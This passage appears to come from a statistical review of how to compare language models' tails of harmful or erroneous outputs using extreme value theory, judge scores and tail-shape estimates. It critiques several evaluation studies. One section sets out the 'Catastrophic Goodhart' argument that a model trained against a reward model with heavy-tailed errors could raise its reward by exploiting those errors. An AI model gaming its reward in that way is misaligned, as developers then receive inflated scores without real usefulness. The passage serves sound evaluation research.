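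Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), GPT-OSS judges spread their ratings of mathematical solutions over most of a 1–10 scale, while Qwen judges gave mostly scores near 10. Rewording the instructions for the GPT-OSS judges changed the scores but hardly changed the ranking, with rank correlations above 0.9. However, ξ depends on the distances between scores, so a judge could identify the same worst outputs under two sets of instructions and still produce different estimates of ξ.

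### Scores at the ceiling

Suppose a fixed share of outputs scores exactly the maximum, B. Zhou proves that as the threshold rises towards B, these outputs make up more and more of the exceedances and the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ tends to −1. A GPD with ξ = −1 is a uniform distribution between the threshold and the highest score, so it describes a spike at the top poorly. The estimate results from fitting a GPD to scores with a hard limit.

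This can also happen when scores are only nearly equal. In Zhou's examples, the toxicity classifier gave a fictional threat, a football fan's complaint and a quoted argument scores between 0.995 and 0.998. If one of two models produces more outputs with scores this high and close together, its estimated shape will tend to be lower, so the worse model can appear to have the lighter tail.

A different problem, censoring, arises if real severity continues beyond the top of the scale, as when a judge gives 10 to everything from a serious failure to a catastrophic one. Wang and Xiao (2020), in *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data*, simulated heavy tails with ξ = 0.5 and capped the largest values, then applied the Hill estimator to the top 5% as if nothing had happened. These are the results for data from a GPD:

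| Observations | Share capped | Average error in ξ | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.18 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −0.04 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 1% | −0.18 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | −0.04 | 73% |

Suppose two models have this same tail shape, but 1% of one model's outputs reach the ceiling and only 0.1% of the other's do. Their estimates would differ by about 0.14 on average, which is more than Zhou's minimum of 0.10 for a publishable difference, and using more prompts would make this false difference look more certain.

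Wang and Xiao handle capped scores by changing the likelihood so that a capped score contributes only the probability of exceeding the ceiling, while an uncapped score contributes its GPD density as usual. With 1,000 observations and 1% capped, their 95% intervals for ξ had good coverage but were about 1.4 wide. Their fixed-k intervals were about 0.73 wide, but that method assumed ξ was between 0 and 1, so even these intervals ruled out very little.

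Converting probabilities to log-odds undoes the compression near the ceiling of 1, provided the software stored enough decimal places. No conversion can recover differences among outputs that all received the maximum score of 10, so those scores need the censored likelihood or a finer rubric.

### Ties from a ten-point rubric

A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 may leave only two or three distinct values above the threshold. Suppose 50 outputs score 8 or more, with 30 rated 8, 12 rated 9 and 8 rated 10. If each rating covers one unit of severity and a 10 means "10 or worse", these counts match an exponential tail exactly, so the estimate of ξ is 0. Moving one output from 9 to 10 raises the estimate to 0.16, moving two raises it to 0.35, and moving three raises it to 0.57. The fit is also nearly impossible to check, because two parameters can match almost any split among three ratings.

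Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, argue that the ordinary GPD is unsuitable for discrete scores because it is continuous, so ties have zero probability, and because the theory behind it does not cover some common discrete distributions, such as the Poisson. Their discrete version gives each whole number k the probability that a GPD value falls between k and k + 1. In their simulations, it performed better than the ordinary GPD when there were many ties and about the same otherwise. However, they only consider distributions without an upper limit, so the method suits counts better than ratings that stop at 10.

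A finer scale helps less than its number of points suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 responses and found that a 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found frequent ties and crowding near the top of 1–5 and 1–10 scales. In both studies high scores meant good responses, so a judge scoring severity might crowd its scores in a different part of the scale.

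### Rare errors and mixed tails

When serious failures are rare, even an accurate judge can fill the tail with mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses this using the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of other cases it leaves unflagged):

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

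Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are serious failures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 9 of the real failures and about 100 harmless outputs, so more than 90% of its flags are wrong.

MagicSchool had this problem with its AI products for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that 2.5 million evaluations found 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second judge did not confirm. On a separate synthetic benchmark, only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct. The team switched some judge models, rewrote rubrics to require clear failures, and, for most evaluators, counted an output as a failure only if several runs of the judge all failed it. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were correct. Repeated runs remove random errors, but not errors the judge makes every time it reads the same output.

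Such errors can also bias ξ. Suppose a model's real tail is exponential with σ = 1, and the judge wrongly gives one exceedance in 100 an excess of 8. At a 5% exceedance rate, that is one bad score in 2,000 outputs. With unlimited data, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ would converge to about 0.11 instead of 0. If another model's style doesn't trigger the error, the comparison will show a false difference in shape, and collecting more prompts won't remove it.

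Correct scores can also mislead if the tail contains several kinds of output. Suppose four fifths of a model's exceedances are insults and one fifth are dangerous instructions, both with exponential excesses, but with σ = 1 for the insults and σ = 3 for the dangerous instructions. Probability-weighted moments would give the combined tail a shape of about 0.21, although neither part is heavy-tailed. If only one in 20 of another model's exceedances were dangerous instructions, its shape would be about 0.08. The gap of 0.12 reflects a real difference in what the models produce, but extrapolating from it would be misleading, because far enough out only the dangerous instructions remain and both tails are exponential with σ = 3.

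Zhou scored completions by how improbable their words were under another language model. The highest-scoring completions included stray JavaScript, an end-of-text marker and oddly worded instructions, and a single generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) did not fit this mixed tail. Zhou suggests using a scorer that targets one type of content, or a statistical model with several components.

### Tests on raw judge scores

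Researchers often check a judge against a small set of human ratings, report high agreement, and then run statistical tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this and found that high agreement does not prevent false positives. On five-point ratings, the false-positive rate was worst when quadratic-weighted kappa, a standard agreement measure, was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect. The rate returned to the nominal 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. This is probably because low random error in the judge's scores makes a small systematic bias easier to detect, and the test cannot distinguish that bias from a real difference.

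An example with real data used 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six judges agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.66. A test for differences between topics gave p = 0.0002 with the judges' average scores and p = 0.47 with the human scores for all 860 essays. The judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

Arawjo corrects for such bias with a method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). People score a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator calculates

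corrected average = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the sample.

The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both terms. With 30 human scores per topic, the corrected test on the essays gave p = 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays for human scoring, the test found a significant difference 5% of the time. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per condition and insists that the sample be random.

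Nobody has shown that this correction works for tail shape. Arawjo validated nine tests, all of which compare averages or ranks. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes a version for quantiles, which corrects the share of scores below each candidate level, so it might help with a threshold or a failure rate. But ξ is estimated from the exceedances, and a random sample of 30 outputs contains only 1.5 scores above the 95th percentile on average. To collect 50 exceedances by random sampling, people would have to score about 1,000 outputs, which in many evaluations means all of them. An evaluator could sample the top scores more heavily and give them less weight to compensate, but Arawjo leaves such stratified designs to future work.

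### Goodness-of-fit tests

Zhou checks each fit with the Anderson–Darling test, one of the goodness-of-fit tests that can also guide the choice of threshold. It works as follows:

1. Fit a GPD to the k excesses.
2. Replace each excess by the fitted probability of a smaller one. If the GPD is right, these k values should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Measure the departure from an even spread, giving extra weight to values near 0 and 1.
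4. Compare the result with what samples from a GPD of the estimated shape would give. Tables for a fully known distribution would be wrong here, because the fit has already adapted to the data.

*Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* compared four tests on 10,000 samples per setting, and the Anderson–Darling test usually had the highest power. The table shows how often that test rejected the GPD at the 5% level. The mixtures draw half their values from each of two GPDs with σ = 1.

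| True distribution | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 200 | k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 13% | 28% | 69% | 98% |
| Mixture, ξ = −0.4 and 0.4 | 19% | 24% | 45% | 80% |
| Mixture, ξ = −0.25 and 0.25 | 6% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| Mixture, ξ = 0 and 0.4 | 7% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| GPD, ξ = 0.25 | 7% | 5% | 7% | 6% |

With 50 exceedances, the test rejects the mixture of shapes 0 and 0.4 about as often as it rejects a true GPD. Increasing the sample to 400 exceedances barely improves detection, because a single GPD fits this mixture closely over the range of the data. The lognormal row also overstates the test's power for tail work, because those samples came from the whole distribution, and the upper tail alone looks much more like a GPD.

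In Zhou's pilot, with 100 exceedances per condition, all four fits passed the goodness-of-fit test, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86, even though the high shape estimates were artefacts of the probability scale. A rejection is more informative than a pass, but with a ten-point rubric it may only reflect tied scores.

### Checks before claiming a difference

The most useful check is again to read the outputs behind the top scores, which takes about an afternoon with 50 exceedances per model. This catches scoring mistakes and shows whether the tail mixes several kinds of failure. If it does, the evaluator can compare the models on each kind separately, though each comparison will have even fewer exceedances.

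People should then rescore those outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Both models need rescoring because selecting the highest scores also selects scores that are too high by mistake, and rescoring will tend to lower them. The raters should also see a random sample from below the threshold, to look for failures the judge missed. A small sample gives limited reassurance. If people check 100 of the 950 outputs below the threshold and find no serious failures, as many as 26 could remain undetected at 95% confidence, compared with the 50 outputs above it.

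Finally, the evaluator should refit both models on a second scale, chosen in advance for a stated reason, such as the estimated cost of each failure. Under the conversion formula, if both models share a threshold, the difference in ξ changes by the difference in σ times g″/g′. If the model with the larger ξ also has the larger σ, it keeps the larger ξ near the threshold on any scale that stretches the upper end, but the order can reverse on a scale that compresses the upper end. If a different model has the heavier tail on each scale, the evaluator should report both results and limit any claim to the scale that supports it.

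## What have comparisons of language models' tails found?

Few published studies compare language models by the shape parameter ξ, and none convincingly shows that two models differ in it. The most careful is Zhou's, from June 2026.

### Zhou's protocol

Zhou tested whether ξ adds information beyond the average score and the tail magnitude by looking for two models that match on both but differ in tail shape. The candidates were the open-weight models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one completion for each of 30,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a data set for testing how readily models produce toxic text. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, gave each completion a probability of being toxic.

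Zhou set rules in advance for accepting a difference in shape. In their final form, a pair of models has to pass five checks:

1. The 95% interval for the difference in average score lies within ±0.10 on the log-odds scale.
2. The 95% interval for the difference in tail magnitude over the worst tenth lies within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. Each model's excesses pass the Anderson–Darling goodness-of-fit test, with p above 0.05.
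5. Each model's estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentiles up or down.

A pair that passes all five shows a difference only if the two 95% intervals for ξ do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. The tolerances for the average and the tail magnitude are fairly strict. A shift of 0.10 in log-odds would raise the models' average toxicity from around 0.003 to about 0.0033.

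### Three apparent findings

Zhou describes three results that a less careful analyst might have published. One came from a pilot that compared Qwen2.5-3B with and without random noise added to the numbers that represent the input words. With 2,000 prompts per version, the estimates of ξ were 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, they were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

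The pilot failed the check on sample size because it had only 100 exceedances per version. Even without that check, its results gave reason for doubt. The 95% intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, overlap heavily, and the large-sample formula gives a p-value of about 0.27. The full run does not rule out an effect of noise, however. With about 1,500 exceedances and shapes near 0.9, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.13 to 0.15.

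The other two apparent findings came from comparing the four models. The table gives Zhou's estimates of ξ on three scoring scales, with 95% intervals in brackets. Scores in the last column measure how improbable each completion's words are according to Qwen2.5-3B.

| Model | Toxicity probability, 95th percentile | Toxicity log-odds, 99th percentile | Improbability of the text, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
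| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 (0.82 to 0.99) | −0.004 (−0.13 to 0.11) | −0.35 (−0.43 to −0.28) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 (0.89 to 1.07) | −0.055 (−0.23 to 0.05) | −0.12 (−0.20 to 0.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 (0.84 to 1.02) | −0.099 (−0.22 to −0.01) | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 (1.12 to 1.30) | −0.179 (−0.27 to −0.09) | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.18) |

On the probability scale, Mistral-Nemo's interval lies above all the others, so it appears to have the heaviest tail. But its estimate of 1.21 cannot describe these scores, because a GPD with that shape has an infinite mean and a probability cannot exceed 1. The GPD also failed the goodness-of-fit test for three of the four models, including Mistral-Nemo. At the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's estimate fell to −1.01. Zhou attributes this to the classifier's scores bunching up just below 1. At that threshold, 9% of Mistral-Nemo's exceedances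 scored above 0.95. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, all four models passed the test at the 99th percentile, and Mistral-Nemo had the lowest estimate instead of the highest.

The third apparent finding was on the log-odds scale, where Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks and met both criteria for a difference, with estimates 0.139 apart. No pair did so at any other threshold. The pair then failed the stability check, and Zhou concludes that the difference was a chance result of trying several thresholds.

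That conclusion seems too strong. With 900 exceedances per model, the large-sample formula gives this difference a p-value of about 0.002. Multiplying by 30, to correct for six pairs at five thresholds, gives about 0.05, and this correction is too strict because the thresholds share most of their data.

The stability check is also hard to pass. Even if two models' excesses followed a GPD exactly, with ξ near 0, the pair would pass the check at the 97th percentile only about half the time, according to the earlier formula for estimates that share exceedances. Most failures would come from the 99th percentile, where 300 exceedances give a noisy estimate.

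Zhou's explanation of the pair's failure does not quite match the reported numbers. Zhou says that Qwen's estimates at the 95th and 99th percentiles both differ by more than 0.05 from its estimate of 0.008 at the 97th, but the table gives −0.004 at the 99th, a difference of only 0.012. Llama-3.1-8B's estimate also changes by only about 0.03 between the 97th and 99th percentiles, so the pair must have failed because of a change between the 95th and 97th. If one GPD fitted everything above the 95th percentile, a change of more than 0.05 between those two thresholds would be over two standard errors. The instability may therefore mean that the 95th percentile is too low a threshold, in which case it is only weak evidence against the result at the 97th.

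Zhou also notes that Qwen's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.168 across a scan of thresholds, and treats this spread as noise. But the scan starts at the 70th percentile, where a model has 9,000 exceedances and a standard error of about 0.01. Much of the spread is therefore probably a real change in the effective shape as lower thresholds include more ordinary scores. The difference of 0.139 could still be due to chance, but these checks do not show whether it is.

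### The verdict on six pairs

For the final comparison, Zhou used log-odds and the 99th percentile. The three pairs that include Mistral-Nemo failed the checks for matching average and tail magnitude by a wide margin, with those quantities differing by factors of 2.3 to 2.8 on the original probability scale. Two more pairs matched on the average, but their intervals for the difference in tail magnitude extended past the tolerance.

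That left one pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their shape estimates differed by 0.095 and their intervals overlapped, so they met neither criterion. Zhou concluded that no pair showed a difference in shape. Halving the tolerances leaves no pair to compare, and doubling them admits three pairs, none of which differs by more than 0.10 in shape.

When Zhou rescored the completions by the improbability of their words, the GPD failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles, so the protocol ended before the shape comparison. Without that test, an analyst could have reported that Mistral-Nemo's ξ exceeds Qwen's by 0.48, with intervals far apart. The four models' order on this scale is the reverse of their order on the log-odds scale.

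Some of the gap probably arises because Qwen2.5-3B was both one of the models compared and the model used to score the completions. Zhou's sampling settings excluded the least likely words at each step, so Qwen's own completions could contain few words to which Qwen assigns very low probability. The other models' completions were not restricted by Qwen's probabilities.

### Does the study pass its own checks?

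The final comparison does not follow the protocol. The 99th percentile of 30,000 scores leaves 300 exceedances per model, below the minimum of 500 and far below the 1,570 that Zhou's sample-size bound requires for a difference of 0.10. The stability check also cannot be run as defined, because it involves raising the threshold by two percentiles, which is impossible from the 99th. Zhou says that this threshold passes the check, but that can only be true if the check used only lower thresholds.

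Zhou originally planned to use the 95th percentile on the probability scale. Zhou switched to log-odds after the GPD failed on the probability scale, and chose the 99th percentile because all four fits passed there. Zhou discloses both changes. However, a bad fit is more likely to pass with the 300 exceedances above the 99th percentile than with the 1,500 above the 95th.

It is also unclear when Zhou fixed the tolerances for the average and the tail magnitude. Zhou lists them, in log-odds units, as part of the design made before the 30,000-prompt runs, but also says those runs prompted the change to log-odds. The timing matters because the only admissible pair would have failed if the tolerances had been half as large.

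The more serious problem is low power. With 300 exceedances per model and shapes near 0, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in shape of about 0.23. Zhou's requirement that the intervals not overlap raises that detectable difference to about 0.29. Under this requirement, a test would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 6% of the time.

The estimated difference of 0.095 is therefore inconclusive. Combining the two models' intervals gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.06 to 0.26. A true difference of 0.19 would fit the estimate as well as no difference would. The comparison also could not have shown that the shapes are within 0.10 of each other, even with an estimate of zero, because the 90% interval for the difference extends about 0.13 either side of the estimate.

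A paired analysis might have helped somewhat, since all four models answered the same prompts. But a difference of 0.095 would be significant only if the two shape estimates had a correlation of at least about 0.6, which is high for estimates based on each model's worst 1% of outputs.

Zhou is open about much of this. The paper's own reading of the verdict is that the one available pair showed no effect as large as the floor, which is different from showing that no effect exists. Zhou also lists these limits:

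- The study covers one data set, four models and two ways of scoring.
- The tolerance in the stability check is a rule of thumb.
- The protocol has never accepted a difference in real data, so nobody knows how it behaves when one exists.
- An analyst could use the same sequence of steps (find a problem, change the scale, choose a new threshold) to produce a positive result.

The protocol is sounder than the comparison. An analyst who applied its checks would not have reported the reversals in the table as differences between models. The study cannot support a general claim that tail shape adds nothing beyond the average and the tail magnitude.

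### Heavy-tailed errors in reward models

Researchers are interested in tail shape partly because of a theorem about reward models. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. The score is imperfect, so we can write it as true usefulness plus an error. To keep the language model from exploiting the errors, developers usually penalize its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its distribution of outputs has moved.

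Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. The idea is to pick a very high reward t and make outputs above t just common enough to occur with probability 1/t. Each of them earns more than t, so the average reward rises by about 1 or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(1/t) × log[1/(t × P(reward > t))],

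where P is the original model's probability.

If the reward has an exponential tail with σ = 1, P(reward > t) is e^(−t), and the KL divergence from the original model approaches 1 as t grows. If the reward has a Pareto tail with ξ = 0.25, P(reward > t) is t^(−4), and the KL divergence is about 3 log(t)/t, which is 0.02 at t = 1,000 and keeps falling towards zero. A model's average reward can therefore rise by any amount while its KL divergence from the original stays close to zero. If the extreme rewards are errors, the model may not become any more useful.

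If usefulness and error are instead both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises usefulness without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that usefulness and error don't seem to be independent in practice. Their theorem for heavy tails proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not produce them.

Their definition of a heavy tail is broader than ξ > 0. It covers any tail that thins more slowly than every exponential, including the tail of the lognormal distribution, for which the limiting value of ξ is 0. Even a perfect estimate of ξ = 0 would therefore not rule out a dangerous heavy tail.

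Kwa and colleagues also measured two small open reward models, Starling-7B and one based on Pythia-1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama-7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama text looked roughly normally distributed, as did Pythia's for the random tokens. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

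They judged the tails by eye, from histograms, probability plots and Hill plots with standard errors. They did not choose a value of k, fit a GPD or test whether the two models differ. For Starling on random tokens, the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the plot and fluctuated elsewhere. This is little evidence of how heavy the tail is, because a Hill estimate is always positive and depends on where zero is, which is usually arbitrary for a learned reward.

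A separate search for token sequences with extreme rewards also found nothing alarming. The best sequence it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise average reward by about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards are consistent with light tails, which they note suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed. They also note that they could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

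### Later measurements of rewards and token scores

Theorists have continued to study heavy tails, as in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), but measurements are harder to find. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated a separate tail for each of 500 prompts. They scored 1,024 responses per prompt with a reward model and applied a version of the Hill estimator to each prompt's 32 highest scores. The estimates varied widely between prompts, and *Best-of-Tails* uses this variation to decide how aggressively to pick the highest-scoring response.

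Hsu and colleagues use "heavy" in nearly the opposite sense to the GPD. They rescale rewards to have a maximum of 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near that maximum. Their estimate of κ corresponds to ξ = −κ, so every tail is bounded and the "heaviest" has the lowest ξ. The result also depends on the assumed maximum. With 32 scores, the standard error is about 18% of the estimate, so some of the variation between prompts is noise. Hsu and colleagues warn of high variance with fewer than 50 responses.

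*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) reports Hill indices of 1.5 to 2.3 for log-ratios of token probabilities, across several data sets and models. These are values of 1/ξ, so the shapes are between 0.43 and 0.67. The paper also reports that sub-gamma distributions fit 85% of the combinations well. A sub-gamma tail thins at least as fast as an exponential one, so it cannot have a shape that high. As with the reward models, the apparent heaviness may come from the Hill estimator.

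### The lengths of GPT-4o's responses

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, studied response length rather than harm. Word counts avoid two of the problems in Zhou's data because they have no classifier ceiling and need no judge. The team collected 14,301 GPT-4o responses to factual questions, some at temperature 0 and some at 0.7. At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely word at each step, and at 0.7 it samples more randomly.

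For 7,356 responses at temperature 0.7, one study fitted a GPD to response lengths above the 95th percentile (about 109 words) and estimated ξ = 0.362. Above the 97th percentile, the estimate was 0.183. The study reports neither the number of exceedances nor an interval for either estimate. The percentiles imply about 368 and 221 exceedances, for which the large-sample formula gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.22 to 0.50 and 0.03 to 0.34.

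The estimates at the two thresholds share most of their data, so the gap of 0.18 between them is large, about three standard errors. A single GPD probably does not describe everything above the 95th percentile. The fit at that threshold also predicts about four responses longer than 680 words, but the longest was 680.

The rule that selected the 97th percentile is biased towards thresholds where the shape parameter ξ is near zero. It adds a penalty for the size of ξ to the measure of fit, and the penalty is around 100 times as large as the fit term, so in practice the rule selects the threshold where ξ is closest to zero.

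Jiao and colleagues also describe the lengths as having a bounded distribution, apparently because they misread their software's output. They fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family meant for maxima, to all the responses and obtained a shape of −0.41. SciPy, which they used, reverses the usual sign, so their fit has a positive ξ of 0.41, which means a heavy tail. If the distribution were bounded, its upper limit would be about 61 words, yet 5% of the responses were longer than 109. The same mistake may explain why they call one change in the shape a thinner tail in one place and a thicker tail in another.

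Jiao and colleagues compare models using these GEV fits, with 200 responses each from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and 600 from DeepSeek-V3. With the sign corrected, the shapes are 0.40 for Qwen3-8B, 0.37 for Qwen3-14B and 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. They suggest that the larger Qwen model has less extreme variation. But scaling their interval for GPT-4o to 200 responses gives a standard error of about 0.08 for each Qwen model, so the difference of 0.03 is well within sampling error. DeepSeek-V3's shape differs from GPT-4o's by far more than sampling error would explain. However, the fits include every response, so that difference describes the whole distribution of lengths and may not hold in the tail.

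### The severity of factual errors

Wang's comparison of 21 models is the largest of these studies and reports the most differences. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but non-overlapping 95% intervals for the slope b when people scored the errors, and 31 did when language models scored them. The slope measures the tail's scale rather than its shape, ξ, but the way Wang chose cut-offs is a problem for any tail comparison.

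Wang reports a cut-off, a count and an interval for every model. An automatic rule chose each model's cut-off, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 on the 4-point scale and left between 41 and 6,307 errors per model. With judge scores and the same cut-off for every model, the number of separated model pairs was 22 at 1.5, 38 at 2.0, 27 at 2.5 and 2 at 3.0.

Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which appears to have a heavier tail than Ministral-14B at the same error rate. In the full run, the cut-off for DeepSeek was 0.5, so its slope describes all its errors, most of them mild. The cut-off for Ministral was 2.5. Wang's counts of errors per million queries, from an earlier and smaller batch with judge scores, show no sign of a heavier tail for DeepSeek:

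| Severity at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

The bottom row represents two actual errors for DeepSeek and three for Ministral.

Wang also reports that larger models have heavier tails, based on a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and b among 14 models. At a fixed cut-off of 1.5, the correlation is +0.84. Wang attributes the heavier tails to larger models making fewer small slips but a higher share of outright fabrications. The cut-offs could also produce this pattern. The scale ends at 4.0, so no error can exceed a cut-off of 3.0 by more than 1 point, which pushes b up. Five of the six models with that cut-off in the full run have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

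Simple counts of severe errors separated the models better than slopes did. Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar overall error rates but significantly different rates of severe errors (severity 3.0 or more) after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Other recent work compares tail probabilities without comparing tail shapes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long responses to prompts from the same artificial distribution. Angell and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to 313 harmful requests. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples. By 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

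## What can be compared when the shape cannot be estimated?

An evaluator who cannot estimate ξ can compare a quantity that can be estimated from fewer extreme scores, as Wang did with counts of severe errors. The other options are to add assumptions about the tail or to sample in a way that produces more extreme outputs for the same budget.

### Counts of serious failures

Fisher's exact test can compare how often two models' outputs fail, meaning they score above a level the evaluator fixed in advance. It needs no assumption about the tail above that level. Suppose one model has 3 failures in 1,000 outputs and another has 12 in 1,000, and all the outputs are independent. If the two failure rates were equal, each of the 15 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as 3 to 12 would occur about 3.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.035).

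The same 15 scores contain almost no information about shape. For two exponential tails, the large-sample formula gives the difference in ξ a standard error of 0.65, so the estimates would have to differ by about 1.3 to be significant. With only 3 exceedances from one model, the formula understates the standard error.

The normal approximation for comparing two rates gives p = 0.02 for these counts, which overstates the evidence. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against such approximations when a test set has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. The approximation is also unreliable in larger test sets when failures are rare, because its reliability depends on the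 number of failures. With no failures in 1,000 outputs, it gives an interval of zero width, while an exact 95% interval extends to a failure rate of 0.37%.

Bowyer and colleagues find that intervals based on Fisher's test always reach their stated coverage but are wider than necessary. They recommend instead a Bayesian method that starts from a uniform prior on each model's failure rate. After s failures in n outputs, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. The evaluator draws a few thousand pairs of rates from the two models' distributions and takes percentiles of their difference or ratio. With 3 failures for one model and 12 for the other, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.2 to 13, compared with 1.1 to 22 for the exact method.

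Part of that gain comes from the prior, which in effect adds one failure to each model's count and pulls the ratio from 12/3 towards 13/4. Both intervals are worth reporting when counts are this small.

If the models answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which exactly one of them fails help show which model fails more often. Suppose both models fail on 2 prompts, only the first fails on 1, and only the second fails on 10. The exact version of McNemar's test then gives p = 0.012. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues let each cluster have its own success rate, which varies around the model's overall rate. An evaluator who has several outputs per prompt could treat each prompt's outputs as a cluster.

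All these methods assume the judge's scores are accurate, so the evaluator may first need to correct them using a random sample of human scores.

### Tail magnitude

A count treats an output just above the level and a catastrophic one alike, whereas tail magnitude also reflects severity. Its standard error is about

√[(V + (1 − p)m²)/k],

where p is the fraction of outputs in the tail, k is their number, and m and V are the mean and variance of their excesses over the cut-off. For the worst 5% of 1,000 outputs from an exponential tail with σ = 1, this is 0.20.

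Abhishek and colleagues handle this uncertainty more carefully than most. They resampled their 901 prompts 10,000 times, keeping all 11 models' scores on each prompt together, and calculated an interval for the difference in tail magnitude between each pair of models. The interval excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs. They report no correction for the number of pairs, so a few of the 44 may be due to chance. Using the worst 10% or 2.5% instead of the worst 5% swaps only one pair of models in the ranking.

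Abhishek and colleagues' main example of what averages hide is weaker than it looks. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat have average scores of 1.21 and 1.30, and tail magnitudes of 5.29 and 5.73. The paper calls this a "decision flip", but DeepSeek-Chat is worse on both measures, and the interval for the difference in tail magnitude (−0.23 to 1.25) includes zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do rank differently on the two measures, but the gap of 0.28 between their tail magnitudes would have a standard error of about 0.30 if the samples were independent. Testing both models on the same prompts would make this gap significant only if the two tail magnitude estimates had a correlation above about 0.8.

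The scores also depend on an arbitrary constant, and resampling prompts does not reveal this dependence. Each of the four harm ratings h, which run from 0 to 1, contributes −log(1 − h + 0.000001) to the total, so a rating of exactly 1 contributes 13.8. With a constant of one billionth, it would contribute 20.7. Each model's tail contains only about 45 prompts, so a single rating of 1 can add about 0.3 to the tail magnitude.

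Tail magnitude is a poor substitute for ξ when only the shape differs. Models A and B from the toy pair have the same tail magnitude over the worst 5%. Detecting their difference in tail magnitude over the worst 1% with 80% power would take about 49,000 prompts per model, compared with 6,440 for a test of ξ if the GPD holds.

### Stochastic dominance

Comparing counts requires choosing a level, and comparing tail magnitude requires choosing what fraction of the scores to include. Stochastic dominance requires neither choice because it compares the whole distributions. For severity scores, one model has first-order dominance over another if, at every level, it is no more likely to exceed that level. Anyone who considers higher scores worse should then prefer the dominant model. Changing the scale does not affect this result as long as the scores stay in the same order, but it can change ξ.

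Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. It requires one model's tail magnitude to be no higher than the other's for any fraction of their worst outputs. Everyone for whom harm grows at a constant or increasing rate with the score should then prefer that model. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applied dominance to comparisons of language models. It cites Leshno and Levy's earlier work on "almost" dominance, which allows small violations.

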